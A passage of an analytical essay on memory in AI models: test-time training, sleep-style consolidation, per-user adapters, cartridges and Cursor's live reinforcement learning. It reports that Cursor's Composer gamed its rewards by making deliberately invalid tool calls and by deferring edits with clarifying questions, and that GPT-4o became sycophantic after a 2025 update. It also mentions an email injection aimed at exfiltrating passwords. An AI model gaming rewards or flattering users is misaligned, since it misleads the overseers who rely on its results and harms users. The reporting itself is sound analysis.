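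Tandon and colleagues compared a later version of these layers with ordinary attention in models of 760 million weights. On texts of about 8,000 tokens, the layers had a loss of 2.818 and attention had 2.827 (lower is better). The longest test of Titans is in *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), which used BABILong, a benchmark that scatters the facts needed for an answer through very long texts. Large commercial models such as GPT-4 failed beyond 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, while Titans maintained its performance up to about a million. The comparison favours Titans, because the researchers had fine-tuned it for the benchmark but tested the commercial models without fine-tuning.

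In late 2025, Tandon and colleagues replaced the separate loss in each layer with a single loss for the whole network, its error in predicting the next token. They also trained the starting weights for these updates. During training, the system runs the updates on each text as it would in use, then adjusts the starting weights to lower the loss after those updates. In their small-scale test, a model whose starting weights had not been trained this way did only slightly better than one with no memory.

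The method updates the MLP layers (the parts of the network between the attention layers) in the last quarter of the model, once every 1,000 tokens. Alongside each updated MLP, a second one stays fixed to protect what the model learned before release. Attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens. The method needed enough changeable storage to keep up with full attention as texts grew. In a model with 24 layers, updating one or three was not enough, but updating six was.

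With three billion weights and texts of 128,000 tokens, this model had a lower loss than one with full attention and read the text 2.7 times faster. But the researchers also hid a short code in a long text and asked for it back:

| Length of text | Share inside the 8,000-token window | Full attention | Window only | Window plus test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
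| 16,000 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 46% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 100% | 26% | 24% |
| 64,000 | 13% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 99% | 7% | 6% |

The success rate closely follows the share of the text that attention could still access. The fast weights helped the model predict ordinary text, but they seem to have kept almost nothing of the code itself, which means their specificity was very low.

Google's Nested Learning, announced in November 2025, allows more than two update speeds. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a model as a set of smaller learning problems nested inside one another. Their architecture, Hope, has a chain of MLP blocks that update at different rates, for example every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. The designers can choose the loss to suit the task. *Nested Learning* (2025) tested different numbers of levels on finding facts in long texts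 and on answering questions about medical records and research papers. In a later version with sleep phases, Behrouz and colleagues found that Hope beat ordinary in-context learning on all three tasks, and that more levels helped.

### Results from 2026

The latest designs still predict text better than they retrieve details. In *Universal Test-Time Training*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) let all the layers of a model read and write one shared pool of fast weights. Their loss trains the memory to produce an output pointing in the same direction as the stored value. Their model with 760 million weights had a text-prediction loss of 2.577 near the end of 32,000-token texts, compared with 2.598 for full attention. On retrieval tests at that length, it scored 10.2% and full attention scored 23.6%.

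Other work tries to adapt the method to existing models. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes In-Place TTT, which updates some of the MLP weights a model already has, so it doesn't need a new kind of layer.

A released model may be unable to use information that someone writes into its weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Context into LLM Weights*, gave models short invented statements, such as the registry code of a wharf. They trained each model's final MLP layer on one statement, removed the text and asked for the code. Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly 1.5% of the time. The task is nearly trivial when the statement stays in the context.

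The training had mixed the new statement with everything else the model had learned, and nothing marked it as part of the current conversation. Wang and colleagues then linked each statement to a random identifier during training and supplied the identifier with the question, which raised the score to 75.6%. Unfinished tasks were harder to carry over, which matters for anyone hoping to store an agent's plans in its weights. When they trained the same model on an unanswered question and asked it to continue the conversation, it never answered correctly without an identifier, and at most 20.8% of the time with one.

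### How Google's model sleeps

Behrouz and colleagues want a model to alternate between two phases, instead of being trained first and then used. In the *active phase*, the model receives text and its blocks update on their different schedules, passing some of what the fast blocks have learned to the slower ones. This transfer delays forgetting but adds no capacity, so new material must eventually overwrite old.

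The *sleep phase* comes just before a fast block is due to change. Suppose one block updates every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000. The model then sleeps ten times for each update of the slower block. During each sleep, the system does the following:

1. It calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds a small set of trainable weights to the slower block.
3. It compares two versions of the model. The "teacher" is the model as it stands. The "student" already has the fast block's new weights, so it would have lost some of what the teacher knows. The system trains only the added weights, until the student's predictions resemble the teacher's.
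4. It applies the fast block's update and clears any small additions left there by earlier sleeps, which frees space for new learning.

The system therefore consolidates the effect of recent learning on the model's answers. It needs no transcript because the model generates its own training text. In part of the training, the student also completes passages written by the teacher and is rewarded for matching their meaning and wording.

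In the next step, *dreaming*, the model writes practice material about what it has recently learned, and a randomly chosen part of the network brings in unrelated knowledge. The system selects the most promising pieces, trains a separate copy of the model on each, and rewards the model for the pieces that improved a copy's performance. Dreaming builds on SEAL, an MIT method in which, according to MIT News, a model produces its own study material and uses it to update its weights permanently.

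Behrouz and colleagues report these scores, with the text passages removed before the questions about them:

| Test | No extra training | Best competing method | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about one new passage | 31.9% | 46.7% | 48.9% |
| Questions about 200 new passages | 31.9% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| AIME 2024, a mathematics contest | 73.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 68.1% | 68.1% | 69.0% |
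| HMMT 2025, another mathematics contest | 42.4% | 45.1% | 46.1% |
| Visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark | 0% | 72.5% | 80% |

Dreaming accounts for most of the improvement on new passages. Without it, the score on a single passage was 35.7%, not far above the 33.4% from ordinary fine-tuning. The puzzle test had only eight tasks with five attempts at each, and the lead over SEAL was three attempts (32 correct against 29). The mathematics gains are modest too, and on AIME 2025 the model did slightly better (69.2%) without the reward for matching the teacher's meaning.

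A language test bears more directly on memory. Models were given material in Manchu and then Kalamang, neither of which was in their training data, and had to translate both into English. With in-context learning alone, performance fell sharply when they learned one language after the other. A version of Hope with three stages of consolidation did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. Hope with sleep also stayed nearly perfect on BABILong up to ten million tokens, well beyond the length at which Titans failed, though it too needed fine-tuning for that benchmark.

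Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, presents the sleep method as a way for models to keep taking in new facts. Each training step took about four times as much computation as a step of ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same mathematics scores. The models in the main experiments had at most eight billion weights, and the tests were all benchmarks, so they don't show how a model would change after a year of sleeping and waking among real users.

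Several other methods have similar names. In Lee and colleagues' *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026), a model makes repeated passes over recent text to refine its fast weights before the text leaves its cache. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) notes that they tested the method on synthetic tasks designed for the purpose, and asks whether it also helps models trained on web text. The "dreaming" in Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) organises an agent's stored memories and corrects mistakes in them, much as OpenAI's dreaming revises a user's summary. Neither kind of dreaming is test-time training.

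### Discarded, saved or merged

Most test-time training systems discard the fast weights. Cai and colleagues reset them between sequences, and Wang and colleagues describe doing the same when a conversation ends. Such a system is a *short-lived learner*, which adapts during one context and retains nothing afterward, so each conversation still counts separately.

Short-lived here means lasting for one context, which could be a long time. The rota agent used about 200,000 tokens in a working day, so ten million tokens would cover fifty days. If the hospital kept one context open for that long, and the fast weights preserved the agent's plans, the short-lived learner would also be a persisting agent process. The retrieval results suggest it would still need a notes file for the details.

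A provider could instead save the nurse's fast weights and load them for her next conversation, which would extend her per-user lineage. It could also merge them into the weights that everyone uses, which would contribute to a global learner. In the worked example, deleting the matrix W₂ would erase the fact about Tom. Merging it into the common weights might make the student's chatbot very slightly more likely to mention him.

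Saving fast weights doesn't guarantee a strong link. The link would be weak if the weights helped a model predict the nurse's next sentence but couldn't help it recover a code she gave it. A lineage that relied only on such weights might become familiar with her subjects and style but forget her decisions.

The sleep framework doesn't settle which individual results either, because it leaves open whose text the model reads while awake. Tandon and colleagues contrast a human brain, which learns within one person's life, with a chatbot that its provider updates every hour but that is still the same for every user at any given moment. A sleeping model could follow either pattern. In both cases there is good reason to say the model survives sleep, since consolidation explicitly trains the later model to answer as the earlier one did. An agent that continues from a summary of its own session has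 a similar link to its past, but nobody has trained it to match its earlier answers.

### Do changed weights go deeper than changed text?

A model's weights determine how it reads everything in its context, including any notes. Changing the weights can also alter the model's character, as happened with the models trained on insecure code. If character is part of what makes someone the same individual, changing the weights seems to matter more than adding a line to a file.

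Against this, in-context learning may already do the same work. Return to the two shifts, but calculate each update from the original matrix of zeros instead of the latest one. Each pair then simply adds vkᵀ to the matrix. When the Monday morning key comes in, the result is

Wk₁ = v₁(k₁·k₁) + v₂(k₂·k₁) = (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.6)

where k₂·k₁ measures how similar the two keys are. Now suppose the system never changes a matrix at all. It keeps a list of the two pairs, as a key-value cache does, and waits for a question. It then adds up the stored values, giving each one a weight according to how well its key matches. The sum is the same, and so is the answer: (1, 0.6).

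The version with the list is called linear attention. Tandon and colleagues note that both linear attention and ordinary self-attention are special cases of test-time training. Self-attention replaces the small network with a method that answers directly from stored examples. The same calculation can therefore be described as a change in the weights or as growth in the context. Most people wouldn't say that a chatbot becomes a different individual whenever its cache gains a token, so they have little reason to say it does whenever its fast weights are updated.

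The equivalence has limits. Ordinary attention keeps every entry, which is why it could find the hidden codes, while a fixed set of weights has to compress. Fast weights also do something attention doesn't, since adding Tandon and colleagues' updates to a model that could already attend to the whole text lowered its loss by a further 0.018. But the models Wang and colleagues tested used a statement far better when it was in their context than when it was in their weights. Changing the weights can alter a model's general tendencies more than a note does and still be a worse way to remember what someone said. When counting individuals, it seems better to ask what a memory lets later conversations do than to treat weights as special.

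Storing memory in fast weights instead of text affects how long a lineage could last, because fast weights work only with the slow weights that learned to use them. Another company's model can read a text memory, as Gemini can when a user imports her ChatGPT history. If OpenAI had stored what it knew about a user in GPT-4o's fast weights, GPT-5 could not simply have loaded them, and OpenAI would have had to rebuild her memory from her old conversations.

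## Weights trained separately for each user or organisation

Most test-time training systems discard what they learn when the context ends. A provider can instead train a small set of extra weights on one user's history, save it, and attach it to the model in all of that user's later conversations. A nurse's model would then differ from a student's from the start of a conversation, before either user had typed anything.

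### How an adapter works

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer of a language model multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

y = (W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

If the input has d_in numbers and the output has d_out, A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. The rank r is small. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns those into a correction to the output. With r = 1, A would respond to a single pattern in the input, and B would determine the correction made whenever that pattern appears.

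Training W directly adjusts d_in × d_out numbers, but LoRA with rank r trains only r(d_in + d_out). For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reported that the method could train 10,000 times fewer weights than full fine-tuning of GPT-3, with results as good or better on the models tested.

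### Many adapters on one model

*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps each adapter BA separate from the base weights W, because storing their sum would require a full copy of the model for every user. The chip calculates Wx for a batch of requests, then adds each request's own B(Ax). The system keeps adapters in the machine's main memory and moves them to the chip only when a request needs them. A single chip could serve thousands of adapters with little extra work. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), businesses now run thousands of specialised adapters on one base model.

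The nurse and the student can still share a chip, because most of the calculation uses weights common to both and a small part uses each person's own weights.

### Private adapters and retrieved text

Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, compared ways of personalising a seven-billion-weight model on six tasks from LaMP, a benchmark in which a model predicts what a particular person would choose or write. One system looked up relevant items from the user's history and put them in the context. Another trained a private adapter of 4.19 million numbers on that history. Their own system learned a bank of adapter parts from other users, picked parts to suit each new user and request, and trained only eight numbers per person.

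| Task | No personalisation | Retrieved text | Private adapter | Common parts plus eight numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging films (accuracy) | 47.0% | 55.2% | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| Sorting news (accuracy) | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Predicting product ratings (average error, in stars) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| Writing headlines (word overlap) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
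| Writing paper titles (word overlap) | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
| Paraphrasing tweets (word overlap) | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

Private adapters beat retrieved text on every task except news, though the margin on tweets was tiny. Sui and colleagues also found that 32 directions of change, learned from other people's adapters, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in a new person's adapter, while random directions accounted for less than 1%. Much of a "private" adapter therefore seems to reflect what many users have in common, such as how people generally pick a tag for a film.

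Training an adapter on a phone takes more memory than most phones have. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another. The hypernetwork takes examples of the user's writing and produces the adapter's matrices A and B without training on the device. They tested it with two small Google models on Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and paper titles. The generated adapters scored best or nearly best on word overlap in every set-up, and placing examples in the context scored worst of the personalised methods. The adapters improved results on reviews and posts for more than three quarters of users in almost every set-up.

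A hypernetwork places a new user among the people it was trained on. Augenstein and colleagues expect it to serve an unusual person badly, and think only actual training on her own data would help her much. In Sui and colleagues' comparison, trained private adapters beat an earlier hypernetwork on all the tasks except news.

These tasks test how well a model matches someone's taste and style. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) tested factual memory with 50 invented users, each with a 30-turn chat history. Each user's model answered twelve questions, some about facts in the history and some about things the user had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy. When a fact was missing, the model correctly said so 99.0% of the time with retrieved text, but only 8.7% of the time with an adapter, when it usually made up a plausible answer. Giving the adapter version the same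 instruction to admit ignorance that the retrieval version had raised its rate to 53.3%.

Adapters did better on facts the history did contain. Deng gives two figures for them, 56.3% and 73.7%, both well above the 35.3% for retrieved text. Adapters also helped a model predict how 50 real authors would continue their stories, while retrieval barely helped. That advantage disappeared when Deng switched from a Qwen model to a Llama model, so it may depend heavily on the base model. On product ratings, Deng's adapters did worse than always guessing the most common rating, partly because a fifth of their answers weren't in the required format. Sui and colleagues' adapters did well on the same kind of task, probably because they started from a model that had already learned it.

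A nurse who wants replies in her own style might prefer the adapter, but she should want stored text if she needs to check whether she ever told the AI about a colleague's leave.

### Cartridges

A cartridge is a trained replacement for a document's key-value cache. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller cache to have the same effect on the model's answers as the usual one, without changing the model's weights.

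Eyuboglu and colleagues had the model generate questions and answers about one passage after another, then trained the cartridge until the model answered as it would with the passage in its context. Training the cartridge's entries only to predict the document's text produced a model that could recite the document but answered other questions about it poorly. On average, cartridges performed as well as the full text while using 38.6 times less memory. Making a cartridge for a model with eight billion weights took about half an hour on eight high-end chips.

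They also tried storing the same material in a LoRA adapter. As they made the adapter larger, the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With cartridges it fell only to 54.3%. An adapter applies to everything the model reads, whereas the model can largely ignore a cartridge when a question is unrelated to it.

Cartridges are harder to combine than files. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) made one for each of 20 fictional patient records and tested the model with five-way multiple-choice questions. It scored 73.6% with only the right patient's cartridge loaded, but 26.0% with all 20 loaded, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Eyuboglu and colleagues had successfully joined pairs of cartridges made from company reports, so the problem may grow with the number of cartridges. Training the cartridges with others loaded raised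 the score with all 20 to 77.8%.

How much detail a cartridge keeps depends on the material. At a hundredth of the original length, accuracy on the patient records was 77.3%, compared with 87.4% for the full text. On questions about tables in financial reports, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 23.0%.

A cartridge made from a handbook links no episodes, because it wasn't made from conversations, but one made from the nurse's old chats would link all of those chats to her later ones. It would also preserve far more of their content than a page of saved topics does.

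### Gwern's guardian angels

In *Guardian Angels* (2026), the writer Gwern Branwen proposes going much further than a small adapter, by giving each person a model that trains continually to emulate their personality, values and preferences. This model, or angel, would train on its owner's emails, chats and writing, and then use a technique called dynamic evaluation to train on each new exchange as it arrived. When unsure what its owner would want, it would ask her and train on the answer. Copies of the angel would do the work she decided was worth doing.

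Gwern's main complaint about frozen models is that correcting them is wasted effort, because their weights stay the same. Writing each lesson into an instruction file uses up context and can backfire. No context window can hold a lifetime of reading and email, and a search finds only what the model queries for.

Gwern also thinks that examples in the context mostly help a model recognise which problem from its training it now faces, so more examples won't fill a gap left by training. His evidence is that giving a chatbot 100,000 tokens of his writing doesn't get it to write like him.

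Written memory helped in Jung and colleagues' simulated workdays, so the complaint about wasted effort is too strong. But Gwern is probably right that notes convey style badly, and the LaMP results mostly support this.

*Guardian Angels* also makes a security argument. A chatbot that works for anybody may obey an email that tells it to send out its user's passwords. Gwern speculates that an angel with one owner's habits in its weights would treat such an email the way its owner would treat any other scam. But people do fall for scams, so a faithful copy of the owner might too.

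Gwern considers catastrophic forgetting largely solved, because larger models have spare room for new material and replaying a little old data, perhaps 5%, should preserve their other skills. Experiments by Marek and colleagues partly support him, but they covered only small models and a handful of tasks, a much shorter test than decades of training on one person's life.

Gwern also concedes that facts learned through fine-tuning generalise worse than facts in the context. He suspects that training stores each fact along a single path, so the model fails to recall it when a question comes from an unexpected angle. He proposes having the model write paraphrases, questions and commentary about each document and training on those too. Self-study does much the same for cartridges, which is some evidence that the approach can work. Under this method, the angel's memories would consist partly of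 its own interpretations of what its owner wrote.

In the summer of 2026, Gwern was exploring a prototype trained on about a gigabyte of his own text, including more than a million chat messages. Very few people have left such a record, so even if the prototype worked, that would not show that the method works for the nurse.

### Engram and models for teams

Some companies want to train an organisation's knowledge into a model's weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin describe their start-up, Engram, which trains several kinds of adapters for individual teams. They name Notion, Microsoft and Harvey as partners. The training material includes a team's documents and its members' conversations with agents. Engram wants the model to know a company as well as someone who has worked there for several years.

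Biderman says such a model can answer a question in 100 tokens that would take the best general models 100,000, because it doesn't have to search and reread files. He offers this as an example and describes no test. The founders also concede that nobody knows which knowledge belongs in the weights and which should stay in files, and that facts that change often are hard to train in. Engram needs access to a model's weights, so it works most easily with open models.

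Lin argues against one big model for everyone because much of what people want a model to learn is private, and some of it conflicts. The right way to do a task at one firm can be a mistake at another. Lin imagines a future in which "everybody has their own model". As a founder, she has a commercial interest in that future, but her point about conflict is sound, because a single set of weights can't have two opposite habits unless something in the context determines which to use.

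A team adapter links everyone's sessions into one group, and links them more strongly than training on millions of users does, because each conversation makes up more of the data. The agents that use it still resemble a well-trained staff more than a single employee. Two of them would share the firm's habits, but neither would have a record of what the other had done that morning unless they also shared notes.

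Biderman would also like workers to take some of what they taught the model to their next job, without the old employer's secrets. The adapter would then split into two versions, one kept by the firm and a trimmed one taken by the worker.

### A lineage with its own dispositions

Text memory gives the nurse's lineage mostly facts about her, and an adapter also changes how the AI behaves. After a year of her corrections, the AI might check rest days first and keep its drafts short. Those habits would remain even if someone deleted every note on her account.

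A habit alone links conversations only weakly, but an adapter can also carry facts from one conversation to another, though unreliably. Deng's adapters recalled more than half of the facts in a user's history. Combining an adapter with a text store produces a separate lineage for each user, with its own dispositions and records. That lineage is a better candidate for an individual than a file that any company's chatbot could read.

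The training determines whose dispositions the weights encode. If the nurse writes long, chatty emails but wants terse drafts, an adapter trained on her corrections would learn to be terse, while a guardian angel would learn to be chatty because its purpose is to be like her. Gwern holds that personality and values make someone who they are, not autobiographical memories. By that standard, a good enough angel would be more of the nurse and might not count as another AI in her life.

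### When the base model changes

Like fast weights, an adapter can't simply move to a new model. B and A correct the outputs of one particular W, and they respond to patterns as that model's layers represent them. If the new model's matrices have 5,120 columns instead of 4,096, W + BA can't be computed. An adapter is more likely to carry over to an updated version of the same model, and Augenstein and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal, PortLLM, for portable patches that need no retraining as a model evolves. Such a patch should work less well the more the model's internals have changed. The eight numbers in Sui and colleagues' system depend even more on the rest of the system, since they have no meaning without the common parts.

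Gwern proposes keeping a permanent log of everything the owner and the angel have said and done, and training again from the log whenever a better model comes out. The nurse's past conversations would then still affect her future ones, so the lineage continues by the arrow method. The log can't supply anything that existed only in the old weights, such as a knack for guessing which colleague she would call first. The provider could pass some of this on by training the new model to match the old one's answers, as Google's sleep method does between blocks of a single model, but only while the old model still ran.

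One could test how much of the nurse's old model survived by giving the same hundred requests to it, her new model and the student's new model. If her new model behaves more like the student's than like her old one, the new base is shaping its behaviour more than her adapter is. She would still have her records but would have lost most of the AI she had trained, an experience that users who lost GPT-4o might recognise.

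A guardian angel is naturally compared with the nurse herself, and each new version could resemble her more closely than the last without being the same angel. If what matters is how well the angel represents her, nothing is lost by replacing it, but a closer likeness might not comfort her if she had grown attached to the old one.

This assumes that someone kept the log. If a provider deleted the nurse's transcripts to protect her privacy and saved only the adapter, it would have nothing to retrain from when the next model arrived except whatever text it could first generate with the old model.

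## Continual fine-tuning of one shared model on everyone's data

A private adapter stores one person's habits in a few extra weights. A provider can instead keep training the shared weights on how everyone uses the model. The clearest commercial example comes from Cursor, whose code editor lets AI agents write and change software. In March 2026, the company explained how it trains its own coding model, Composer, on users' reactions.

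### Cursor's five-hour loop

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that Cursor repeats several times a day. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which makes a behaviour more likely when a reward follows it and less likely when a penalty does. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor gives its users a *checkpoint*, which is one saved version of the weights.
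2. It collects billions of tokens from their sessions and converts their reactions into rewards.
3. The training system works out how to adjust all the weights and produces a new checkpoint.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the tests show no significant loss of ability, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and starts again.

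The whole cycle takes about five hours, so the reactions concern the same weights, or nearly the same, that the training is about to adjust. With week-old data, the training would partly reward and punish choices the current model no longer makes.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about what the model produced. Cursor hasn't published the formula it uses, but a textbook version of such an update is

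Δθ = η · (1/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ − b) ∇ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ ; θ)

where xᵢ is the context of session i, yᵢ is what the model did, rᵢ is the reward, b is the reward one would normally expect, and N is the number of sessions. If a session went better than expected, the model's choices in it become more probable. If it went worse, they become less probable.

Suppose an engineer asks Composer to convert a pressure log, and its code treats kilopascals as pounds per square inch. She deletes the code and complains. The update makes all of Composer's choices in that session slightly less likely, including the sensible ones, because a single reward doesn't identify the units as the mistake. The sensible choices become more likely overall only across many sessions, because other users reward them. This is one reason the loop needs such large batches.

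Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (the wait for a response) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or the number of users, so it is hard to tell how much difference one developer would notice. A model might also improve the first figure by attempting fewer difficult edits, as Composer learned to do at one point.

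### Two ways Composer gamed its rewards

Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally left sessions with invalid tool calls out of its training data. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other trick Composer learned was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. A question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but the flawed reward kept favouring questions however rarely Composer edited, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

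A habit like this affects everyone who uses the same weights. A developer who always writes precise requests could still get more questions from Composer because of how thousands of strangers' sessions were scored. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training at least makes such tricks easier to catch, because people who need working code complain, whereas cheating on a benchmark just produces a higher score. But this safeguard fails if users like the trick.

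### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

General chatbots learn from their users more slowly. Their makers train on some conversations and ratings, as users' settings and contracts allow, but usually release new weights weeks or months apart. For instance, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly the model's first year.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. ChatGPT praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

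In an account published that May, OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The results of automatic tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

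About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Users' ratings had combined into one change of character that none of them had asked for, and someone who always pressed thumbs-down on flattery got the same new weights as everyone else. OpenAI also said that a user's stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly. The nurse's lineage and the student's would therefore have changed together, perhaps to different degrees.

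### Why general models learn from use more slowly

Cursor can update Composer quickly partly because it needs the model for only one job. Cassano compares a model's weights to a storage drive with limited space, and wants all of that space used for software engineering inside Cursor. If Composer loses some knowledge of poetry in an update, few users will care. The maker of a general chatbot has to preserve knowledge of poetry, code, medicine and Portuguese. Replay protected old skills in the small models described earlier, but a general model has far more skills to protect, and its maker may not have a list of them.

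Feedback from real use is also less informative than feedback from simulated training, where the model can try one task 16 times. If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, and 12 tries succeed, the average is 0.75, so each success scores 0.25 above average and each failure 0.75 below it. A real request normally gets one try, so when the engineer is unhappy, the system can't easily distinguish a poor attempt from a task that nobody could have done well. This problem is harder for chatbots, because a student who gets bad advice about an essay may leave satisfied.

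Longer tasks will delay feedback. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but an agent that works alone all afternoon gets one only when the user comes back. Jackson and colleagues expect this later feedback to be clearer, because the user judges a finished result. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that live training also leaves chips idle for long periods, because each update has to wait for data from the current weights.

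Cassano also points out that live training can't build a model from nothing, because nobody would use a bad model for long enough to train it. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights. Cursor trained it further on code and then on simulated coding sessions before releasing it to users.

Every release can also make the model worse at something it used to do well. Cursor can check a new checkpoint against a fairly compact set of coding tests. OpenAI's tests covered much more and still missed flattery. A company that released new weights every five hours would have five hours to check each release for such problems, about 1,750 times a year.

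### Changing fewer weights

One way to reduce forgetting is to change only the weights most relevant to the new information. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), which also measured the forgetting caused by ordinary fine-tuning, used a model in which each token reads only a few slots from a large memory table. When new facts arrive, the system trains only the slots that are read much more for those facts than for ordinary text.

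The model learned as many new facts this way as it did by the usual methods. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell by 11%, compared with 71% after LoRA and 89% after full fine-tuning. A bad lesson might also be easier to undo, since a provider could restore the few slots that a batch had changed, as long as later batches hadn't changed them too. However, the experiments used a small model and isolated facts. Skills such as debugging probably don't fit into so few slots.

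### Learning from hindsight

Other recent work aims to learn more from each conversation. In *self-distillation*, the same model acts as both teacher and student, but only the teacher gets a hint. After the engineer complains, the hint might be "This log is in kilopascals." Suppose that where the code names a unit, the student gives kilopascals a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 90%. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the correction applies to the actual mistake and requires only one conversation.

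In *Scaling up Continual Learning*, Malde (2026) warns that a hint can contain too much. A student trained on the hint above might start assuming that every pressure log is in kilopascals. Malde's start-up, Trajectory, has a language model rewrite hints to remove the answer. In his example, a user can't log in because a security token has expired, and the rewritten hint only suggests searching the logs. For the engineer, the rewritten hint might be "Check the units before converting."

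The rewritten hint, like a general rule in a shared text memory, contains less about the engineer's conversation and is useful to more people. Training a shared model well may therefore require low specificity, because a detail that helps her can mislead the next user.

Malde's team had more trouble with long tasks. In models of about 120 billion parameters, training became unstable on runs with 50 to 100 tool calls. The student model drifted from what the teacher model would have done, the teacher kept correcting it, and the student began filling its output with words such as "wait" and "maybe". One remedy was to weight each step based on how far the student and teacher differed. Malde reports that, with this and other remedies, a model of that size beat ordinary reinforcement learning on long professional tasks, but he gives no scores. His company collects data continuously but still trains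 in batches and then uploads the new model. He says that fully continual learning remains far off.

*Bringing Continual Learning into Enterprises* (Denton, 2026) describes how Applied Compute, where Denton leads platform research, used self-distillation to train a coding model on records of its past attempts, with a hint that it should finish and submit its work before a deadline of 40 turns. The model went from using the submission tool in about 22% of attempts to 60%, while its code passed the tests about as often as before. The training changed one habit without obvious damage, which is encouraging for a provider that wants to correct a particular fault, but it doesn't show that the model became better at programming.

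Cursor has adopted a version of the technique. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, gives the example of a long session in which the model calls a tool that doesn't exist. One error among hundreds of valid calls barely affects the final reward, so the training system inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and adjusts the weights only for that turn. Cursor also used this for coding style and communication, but didn't say in the announcement whether the hints came from live users.

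### What changed after SpaceX bought Cursor

A shortage of computing power had been holding Cursor back, so it partnered with SpaceX, the owner of the AI developer xAI, to get more. Verdict reports that SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor took effect on 14 August 2026. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November but kept its agent software.

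By then its users' data was going into much larger models. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July, describes a general model that the two companies trained together, using trillions of tokens of Cursor data about how developers and agents work. Neither that announcement nor Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, from August, mentions real-time RL. But Cursor promised to keep offering Composer 2.5 and to release more models of that size, so the five-hour loop may still be running on the smaller model.

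The Grok models come out as numbered versions, like other general chatbots. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), Grok 4.8 had finished its initial training by 10 November but still needed reinforcement learning before its first users could try it. For now, Cursor's data seems to support big, infrequent updates at least as much as small, frequent ones.

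The purchase also made pooling data more contentious. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports one worry about this inside the company. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would withdraw its models from the editor, with a proposed date of 12 November. If developers switched to Cursor's in-house models as a result, more of their work would become feedback on those models.

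### Five parts in a million

How much does one conversation contribute to a learner like this? Cursor says only that a cycle uses billions of tokens, so assume two billion. A conversation of 10,000 tokens then makes up

10,000 / 2,000,000,000 = 0.000005

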